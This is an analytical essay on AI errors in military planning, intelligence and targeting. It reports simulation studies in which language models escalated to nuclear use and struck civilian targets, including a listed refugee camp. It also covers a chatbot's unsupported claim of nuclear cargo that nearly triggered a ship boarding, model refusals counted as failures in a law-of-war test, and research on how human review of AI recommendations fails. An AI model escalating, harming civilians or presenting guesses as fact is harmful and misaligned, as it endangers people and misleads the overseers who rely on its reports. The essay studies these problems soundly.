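The software did best in DASH 3, where the best of several tools got 97% of its options right and people working alone got fewer than half right. A commander who rejected that tool because of its 3% error rate might end up with worse plans. But the comparison favours the software, because it uses only the best tool's score and because the scenario was one that Air Force training does not typically cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The simulation also could not fully include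 weather, which had caused the software to make mistakes in DASH 2, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures manually.

In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes the project's leader, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3. The article defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. By that definition the best tool had some, since 3% of its options were not usable, so the team must have used a narrower definition. "None observed" also does not give an error rate unless we know how many outputs people checked and how closely. Ohlund said the team remained vigilant, especially about language models that may not have learned military jargon.

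Even at a 3% error rate, about 390 strikes in the Iran campaign would have begun with an unusable plan if each of the 13,000 had started from one such option. Crews would presumably notice most of these, because a plan with too little fuel fails a simple check. But "usable" means only that a plan would work, so a workable plan to strike a wrongly identified building still counts as usable. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes the latest sprint, but the published results cover workload and teamwork, not errors.

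### Models in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested what models do when they play national leaders in a crisis. These experiments mostly concern judgement, because the models receive the facts and have to decide how to act on them.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

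In Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, for 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

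| Model | Nuclear threats or signals | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars, but the model had already made extreme choices, issuing a final nuclear warning in one game and expanding a nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini's only strategic war was deliberate. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

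GPT-5.2 was also inconsistent. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Staff who tested such a model in an exercise without deadlines could therefore misjudge what it would advise in an emergency. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. The study also had no human players for comparison, and newer models have replaced all three models it tested.

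None of this is hallucination in the sense used here. If a model describes the situation correctly and then recommends a nuclear strike, its output contains no false statement. Its forecasts can be wrong, as several were shortly before GPT-5.2 struck, but a wrong forecast is not a false statement of fact if it was presented as a forecast.

Drinkall's study is closer to targeting. The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 30 simulations each of an air conflict, with the same model playing all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included 15 strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

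At least one country struck a civilian target in 16.7% of Gemini's simulations, about a third of GPT-4o's and 66.7% of LLaMA's. These are shares of whole simulations, each with up to 252 actions, not shares of decisions that broke the laws of war. If every country used its full allowance of actions, LLaMA's average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation would be about 1.4% of actions, and Gemini's average of 0.90 would be about 0.4%.

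The civilian strikes also came in clusters. Gemini's average works out to 27 strikes, all within five simulations. If they had occurred independently at the same average rate, more than half of its simulations would have had at least one. A short trial could therefore easily miss the problem, but if it appeared in a long operation, it might recur several times. The expected civilian deaths per dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall based these values on past attacks and treats them only as relative measures.

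He acknowledges that he had no human baseline and that offering strikes as half of the options may have encouraged aggression, so the percentages are no guide to real operations. But the models sometimes chose to strike the refugee camp even though it was identified as a refugee camp in the list, and better facts would not fix that failure.

Models can know the relevant rule and still make such choices. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three options, about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. GPT-4o, which struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations, tied for the highest score. ARMOR 2025 comes closer than those simulations to testing for hallucination, because a wrong answer is a false claim about a written rule. If its errors were independent,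 a model with 95% accuracy would answer twenty such questions in a row correctly only about 36% of the time.

A few models refused to answer some of the questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their filters against violent content. Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, since it can leave a soldier without help at a critical moment. That is fair when the answer is in the rulebook. But when nobody knows what is inside a building, a refusal causes a delay without adding a false target to the list.

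## Two errors in the Iran war: the Chinese ship and the Minab school

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. The published evidence suggests that the main cause was an old database entry that nobody had corrected, although many people blamed AI.

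### From a chatbot's answer to aircraft in the air

CNN's reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the near-boarding on 18 September. They relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence of events:

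1. An analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted signals, and concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components.
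3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and halted the operation.

The second use of AI produced no new evidence about the ship, but Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officials learned only shortly before the planned boarding that a chatbot had helped to produce the report, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Comparing the finished report with the chatbot's first answer might not have revealed the error, because a model can accurately reformat a false finding. Finding the error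 required comparing the report with the manifest and the intercepts, which apparently nobody did until the operation was under way.

It is unclear why officials looked again. If the rules required someone to reread the original intelligence before a boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. Schuler reports that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so officials may have caught the error by luck, although boarding operations may have their own rules.

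Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot, and Geo News reports that it could be either a commercial product or a government one. Lillis and Cohen could not determine what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to their requests for comment. The other articles repeat CNN's account, so they do not confirm it independently. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and a boarding might instead have ended in an inspection and a diplomatic protest.

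### Fabrication or faulty inference

Raw Story's headline describes the chatbot as "inventing" a threat, but the article calls the error a bad guess. Those are different failures, and the public details fit several others. The examples below are hypothetical.

| What may have happened | Example | Is it a hallucination? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The manifest lists pumps, and the chatbot writes "centrifuge parts" | Yes | Reading the manifest |
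| Mixed-up sources | An intercept about centrifuge parts concerns another ship | Yes | Checking which ship the intercept is about |
| Faulty inference | The manifest lists pumps, an intercept mentions an Iranian buyer, and the chatbot states that the pumps are for a weapons programme | Yes, because it presents a guess as fact | Asking whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Lost doubt | The chatbot writes "possibly", and the finished report leaves the word out | Yes, in the rewriting | Comparing the report with the first answer |
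| A false source | The manifest itself is false, and the chatbot reports accurately what it lists | No | Evidence from outside the file |

Mixed-up sources or faulty inference seem most likely, because CNN's sources said the chatbot had combined several kinds of intelligence. Fabrication could also have contributed. After wrongly inferring a nuclear purpose, a model may invent a component to fit it, much as Chakrabarti's small models followed one false claim with others. A false source is less likely, because officials found the mistake by going back to the intelligence, which would have been hard if the intelligence had supported the report.

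This counts as a hallucination even though the cargo remains uncertain, because the definition used here includes unsupported claims presented as fact. Officials could see that the file did not support the claim without knowing what the ship carried. But someone who counts only proven falsehoods would have to rely on the CNN source who called the report "entirely false", because no public evidence shows what was on board.

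Retrieval would not obviously have helped, because the chatbot already had relevant documents. It could have replied that they did not establish what the cargo was. Asking the question several times would have helped only if the answer was a guess that changed from one attempt to the next.

### A school in an old target file

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and the ground next to it, according to *Провал разведки и технологий*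 (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

Counts of the dead differ. In March, Livingstone gave at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. In July, CNN (2026) put the number at nearly 200 children and adults. Калинин cites a Bloomberg figure of more than 150, including at least 123 children. In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gave 156, including 120 children.

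Critics suspected AI within days of the strike. The US had reportedly used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic was quarrelling publicly with the Pentagon. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed the people who compile target lists. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, meaning one chosen in advance, and probably came from a list that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had built over decades. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but with outdated information and no comparison of new satellite pictures with old ones, they would have had little reason to doubt it. Yet the pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance,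 and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

One American analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but with a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. US doctrine provides for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

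CNN's July report put more of the responsibility on senior commanders. Three people familiar with the decisions said commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, and had approved some strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Both this account and the story of the lost note could be true, because commanders could have bypassed warnings about old intelligence without ever receiving the analyst's note that this particular site had changed.

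The official investigation might settle this, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Military Times reported that lawmakers wanted to know, among other things, whether a human had verified the target. They demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

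By October the report had been nearly finished for months. But advisers to Defence Secretary Hegseth told staff it would stay unpublished at least until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. It was still secret when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Accounts of what went wrong inside the military therefore come largely from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to another office or to the software.

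### What AI did at Minab

The false description of the school is older than the technology that people blamed for it. Military intelligence had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years, and the analyst noticed that it had changed in 2019. The military added Claude to Maven only five years later. A language model that read the entry and reported a Guard facility would have summarised its source correctly. The entry had probably been accurate once and, like the outdated answer about the Olympics, needed updating.

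The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but the reporting does not establish whether the school was among them. If it was, Claude would have helped pass on an error already in the database, which would be a serious failure of the targeting system but not a fabrication by the model.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. According to Калинин, Maven draws on more than 150 sources of data, and some Central Command staff expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the reported causes, along with old intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir and its critics could both be right, because software can leave an error unchanged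 while people check less carefully because they expect it to catch errors. Albergotti's conclusion in March that humans, not AI, were to blame therefore seems too simple, although he was probably right about where the false information came from.

Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon had also cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on that team examined the Minab site before the strike.

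Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World reports that the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in civilian use. It still cannot correct the official databases. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error, because a simple internet search could have found the school. That is plausible for a system told to search, but the chatbot that examined the Chinese ship also had public information to draw on and still generated a false claim about nuclear cargo.

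Using such a system to raise doubts about a target would be safer than using it to dismiss them. An analyst loses some time if it wrongly reports that a barracks might be a school, but may stop looking if it wrongly reports no sign of civilian use. A chatbot that never hallucinated would probably have prevented the false report about the ship, but it would not have taken the school off the target list.

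### Why nobody can infer an error rate

If CNN's account is right, the ship case shows that a chatbot's false answer to one analyst can lead to an armed operation without anyone checking it against the sources. A wrong target can also pass every stage of review when no generative model has invented anything, as the Minab case shows. Neither case shows how often such errors happen.

To calculate an error rate for reports like the one about the ship, we would need to know how many AI-assisted reports analysts wrote that spring and how many were false. One false report would be 0.1% of 1,000 reports, but only 0.001% of 100,000. Geo News reports that CNN's sources told Lillis and Cohen about similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but the sources gave no public count. Reporters mostly hear about errors that somebody noticed and thought worth leaking. If the troops had boarded the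 ship and found ordinary freight, officers might have blamed a bad tip, and nobody might have connected the error with a chatbot.

The Minab strike does not give an error rate for targeting either. US forces struck roughly 13,000 targets in about the first month, so one wrong target shows only that the error rate was at least 1 in 13,000, whatever the cause. The rate could be much higher, particularly since CNN's sources described several strikes that commanders had approved on badly outdated intelligence. The disaster also does not show that AI makes such errors more common, because people make them too. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error.

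Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He also said that a military cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse unless it assesses the effects of operations that involve them. To measure an error rate, a military would have to record every AI-assisted report and later check a random sample, including reports that nobody had questioned, against what turned out to be true.

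## Whether human review catches fabricated output

Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship by rereading the intelligence behind it, but the school at Minab stayed on the target list through several reviews. Armed forces often promise that a person will check their AI systems' output. The protection this gives depends on what that person can see and do, and experiments with soldiers, cadets and the public show mixed results on how well people check.

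### Approving, vetoing and judging

People can take part in an automated decision in three ways:

- An approver must agree before anything happens (often called a human "in the loop").
- A person with a veto can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead (a human "on the loop").
- A judge has the evidence, time and authority to decide whether a recommendation is right.

Whether an officer must approve a strike or can only veto it matters a great deal when equipment fails, but less when a model has hallucinated. Suppose a system recommends a strike on a truck and the officer's screen freezes for a minute. The missile launches if the officer only has a veto, but not if the strike needs approval. If the model instead mislabels the truck, the officer may see only the words "missile launcher" and a button under either arrangement. An approver who cannot look at the picture adds a delay but no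 new information. An officer with either power can judge the recommendation if they can examine the evidence and refuse, though one with a veto must also be warned early enough.

Meaningful human control is the proposed requirement that people understand what a weapon system does and be able to change it, not just approve it. Human Rights Watch has worked on the consequences of losing such control for more than a decade, according to its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). US policy instead required autonomous weapons to leave their operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI memo apparently dropped this rule, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

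A system can satisfy the US phrase and still lack meaningful human control. Suppose a commander studies an area, confirms that civilians have left, and sends a drone to attack missile launchers there for six hours. A vision-language model on the drone describes each vehicle and decides whether to fire. The commander has exercised judgement over the use of force, and a government could call that level of judgement appropriate for an area without civilians. But nobody sees the individual descriptions, so if an ambulance drives in and the model describes it as a launcher, nobody can correct the mistake. An approval button would not necessarily help, because an operator who saw only the model's description would be approving the same error.

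### What a reviewer needs

Consider a recommendation that reads "Warehouse 14 holds rocket motors. Two launchers entered on Tuesday." To find out whether this is a hallucination, a reviewer needs some combination of the following:

- access to the sources, such as the drone footage from Tuesday;
- independent knowledge, for instance that a flour company rents the warehouse;
- time to use either of these;
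- errors that look different from true statements.

A language model undermines the last of these because it writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. A tired human analyst who is guessing may write vaguely or leave a field blank, but a model fills it in. In tests by Sadi and colleagues, three-quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge. A second pass through the software can also put any claim into the standard layout of an intelligence report. A reviewer with the footage and half an hour can manage without visible signs of error, but one with neither has to rely on the wording, which is almost no evidence of whether the launchers exist.

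Reviewers may also have less independent knowledge than the term suggests. In the Air Force's DASH 3 planning trial, fewer than half of the options that people produced on their own were usable. Breaking Defense reports that some of the problems were obscure, such as protecting a disabled and drifting Navy vessel. A planner who would struggle to solve such a problem can still notice that a plan uses too much fuel, but may miss a subtler mistake.

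Reviewers can accept a false claim, which psychologists call an error of commission, or miss something the system failed to mention, which is an error of omission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses this distinction in its survey of research on over-reliance. A reviewer might make the first error by accepting a report of a launcher that doesn't exist, and the second by not checking for civilian use after a summary wrongly reports "no sign of civilian use". The approval queue can also hide omissions, since it contains only what the system recommended.

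### A thousand recommendations a day

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, reviewing each for two minutes takes more than 33 hours of labour. The middle column below gives a rough idea of what a reviewer could do in the time.

| Time for each | What it allows | Labour per day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Reading the recommendation | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | Opening one source | 33.3 hours | 5 |
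| 20 minutes | Comparing several sources, or old and new pictures | 333 hours | 42 |

Checking every target before a strike would take many hours of work, but a military that can fly hundreds of sorties can find enough people to do it. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of the Iran war. At 20 minutes per target, a final check would have taken about 114 hours a day, or 15 people working eight-hour shifts. Two independent checks would have taken about 30 people.

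Commanders buy these systems partly to save staff and time, which can weaken human review. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that, with Maven, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Much of the work that disappeared was presumably routine copying and searching, but someone who copies a file by hand also reads it and may notice an error, such as a photograph of a playground in a targeting file.

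How much time reviewers get in practice is disputed. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, repeats reports that many Israeli operators approved suggestions from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. A reader quoted the passage on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting about seconds-long decisions is probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the important human judgement was the choice of that confidence threshold, made before any operator saw a name.

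Speed was also the theme of a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the armed forces or a company that makes such systems, so their testimony is better evidence of what the danger is than of how often it occurs. Their point about approval still holds, because a rule that a person must approve every strike can remain in force even if the time for each falls from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

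An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that decision-support systems let forces find and attack even lawful targets faster and on a larger scale. A reviewer who correctly approves targets one by one does not see how many are being attacked overall.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in 1996 as letting automated cues replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". In 2004 Cummings applied the idea to decision-support systems for time-critical work, and much of the military debate goes back to her paper.

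The best-known military cases are older than generative AI. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures, in which the system's tracking and identification went wrong and the units, though people were present, followed their established practice of leaving it on its automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) groups such air-defence incidents with accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot and Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and concludes that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

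People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion, so more suspicion of computers would not prevent every error. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture and some features hidden. They gave an answer, received advice they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

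People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Moderate familiarity with AI went with the most reliance on it, though changing an answer was sometimes the right thing to do. Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice.

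### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The table covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
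| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of trials where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 8.3% is more useful for a reviewer, because the 3.9% also counts trials in which the advice was correct and could not have misled anyone. If 10 of 1,000 daily recommendations were false and reviewers did as well as the cadets, nearly one false recommendation a day would get through. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, so the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft does not explain the whole gap. Their training may explain the gap, but the study cannot show that. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI became far more familiar in that time.

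The 44.4% figure probably overstates how much the cadets distrusted the algorithm, because it counts everyone who did not switch to a correct recommendation. The paper describes these as trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but there were 516 of them, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice should have produced (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). The figure therefore seems to include cadets who already agreed with the recommendation and so had no need to switch. Kahn and colleagues also accept that they cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

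The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, although the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it would be sensible to trust a well-tested adviser more. But a vendor's overstated test results could raise the rate in the same way.

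*Black Box Warfare* used a more realistic setting, a replica of a real targeting system, in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. This is the best evidence against the view that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. However, the participants may have been more careful because researchers were watching and no commander was waiting for the next target. The Australian Army Research Centre's study *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, which simulated decisions about lethal force, also suggests that people may sometimes give no weight to an AI tool's data.

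Soldiers can be sceptical of AI and still be unable to tell which launcher on a list is invented. Review makes a list more accurate only if people reject false recommendations more often than true ones. A reviewer who rejects 30% of recommendations at random stops 30% of the false ones but also 30% of the true ones, so the share of errors in the remaining list stays the same.

### People checking a chatbot's answers

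In these military experiments the machine gave a short recommendation, but a chatbot can add reasons, names and dates. Studies of how people handle such answers are more worrying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 people. Participants could consult an AI assistant while answering an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10.

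Participants did better with accurate advice than with no AI, and worse with faulty advice. Consulting the assistant also made them more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender. Participants followed faulty advice even though checking it took only a little arithmetic, with no need for classified files or knowledge of a foreign port. But nobody's job or life depended on these puzzles, and a trained analyst who expects errors may do better.

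*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice had this effect even when it was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. When a fluent claim has no source, a reviewer's correct response is often "I don't know", meaning "I cannot confirm this", but a screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" does not let them give that answer.

The clearest evidence about professional analysts concerns fake images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) showed 32 US government analysts 40 images each, half real and half AI-generated, with no time limit. The analysts classified 72% correctly. After a 30-minute lesson on typical flaws in AI-generated images, such as deformed hands and inconsistent shadows, they classified another 40, and their accuracy rose by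 9 percentage points.

Training helps, but it helped less with catching fakes than the overall gain suggests. Accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points, which implies a gain of only about 4 points on generated ones. The analysts mainly learned to stop rejecting genuine photographs. With only 32 participants, the estimates are rough, and the overall gain could plausibly be between 2.7 and 15.4 points. The analysts also knew they were looking for fakes, unlike someone reading a routine summary, and invented text lacks visual flaws such as deformed hands that could give it away.

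### Designs that improve review

Links to sources are the most obvious improvement, provided that they lead to something quick to check. A link to one line of a ship's manifest lets a reviewer test a claim about the cargo in seconds. A paragraph from the model explaining why the cargo must be nuclear takes longer to assess and may contain new fabrications. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations made personnel less averse to the algorithm and more thoughtful about its recommendations. The reduced aversion helps when a recommendation is right, but a persuasive explanation of a fabricated one could do harm.

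Telling reviewers to do their own searches is a weaker substitute. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which searching online to check misinformation made people more likely to believe it. A search for "Warehouse 14 rocket motors" mostly finds pages that mention rocket motors, so it would be better to ask what the building is used for.

Another approach is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that such rules, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, reduce over-reliance. In the aircraft experiments, every participant answered before receiving advice, which is one reason to think the cadets' 8.3% is optimistic for an ordinary approval queue, where the recommendation appears first.

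An independent review requires the reviewer to repeat the analyst's work. If each review takes 10 minutes, 1,000 recommendations a day require 167 hours of review, which removes much of the time the software was expected to save. That effort may be justified for a target list, but it clearly isn't for office summaries, where a unit could independently review a random sample instead.

If the system shows its uncertainty, reviewers can spend more time on the recommendations it is least sure of. They could spend 30 seconds on each of the 900 recommendations with the highest confidence and 15 minutes on each of the other 100, for a total of 32.5 hours, or an average of just under two minutes each. They would catch more guesses but fewer of the errors that a model repeats with full confidence, because those would get 30 seconds instead of two minutes. Automated checks are also weak at catching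 these errors, so it would be sensible to give a long review to a random sample of high-confidence recommendations as well, and to every recommendation where an error could kill someone.

Human review doesn't help if the reviewer lacks the authority to reject the output. Kahn and colleagues point out that operating procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who approves a false target under such procedures has followed orders, so training against automation bias would not change the outcome.

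Better models also make review harder in one respect. Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If five reviewers share 1,000 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is false, each reviewer sees a false one about once every five working days. After a month of correct recommendations, spending two minutes to check the source file can feel wasteful.

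Supervisors can keep reviewers alert by planting false recommendations in the queue, as airport security does with images of weapons, and removing them before anyone can act on them. Supervisors can also measure what share of these errors reviewers catch, a figure that no public account of Maven or Lavender includes. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 100 would take 300 planted errors, all of them caught, or about a month of testing at ten a day.

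## What the laws of war and arms-control bodies require

An officer who approves a strike because of a hallucinated fact has not necessarily broken the law, since much depends on what the officer could have checked beforehand. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars may be fought, places the same duties on those who plan and order attacks whether their information comes from an informer, a photograph or a chatbot. It sets no maximum error rate for identifying targets. Governments have spent more than ten years discussing extra rules for autonomous weapons, but most of those rules would not apply to a chatbot that only writes reports, because it is not a weapon.

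### One false sentence in a target file

Suppose a file recommends striking a warehouse where drone footage shows lorries of a type often used to carry rocket motors. An officer has a language model summarise the property records, and the summary includes the sentence "The flour company moved out in May." The records show only that the company's lease came up for renewal in May. The rest of the file is accurate.

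The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to protect people in war, sets out the relevant duties in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by nature, but a warehouse usually qualifies only because of how people use it, so a false statement about who occupies it could determine whether an attacker judges it to be a military objective.

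The ban on attacking civilians and their property does not permit an error rate, such as one mistake in a thousand. But not every mistaken strike is a violation, because commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and the Protocol sets no percentage for how sure they must be. When in doubt, they must presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. The false sentence is harmful because it removes that doubt. If the summary had given only the date of the lease, the officer would have had to ask whether the company was still there.

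A hallucination bears most directly on the duty to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. This is a standard of reasonable care, and it requires more checking when attackers have more time and better sources. A patrol under fire may be unable to look up a lease, but a planner with two days could hardly argue that spending two minutes on the original records was impracticable.

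The ICRC argues that the speed of an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. By the same reasoning, a commander whose software generates 1,000 targets a day should not be excused because nobody had time to check them. A government could answer that whether a precaution is "feasible" depends partly on military considerations, and that hitting many targets quickly may save its own soldiers. The law does not specify how much time is enough to check a target.

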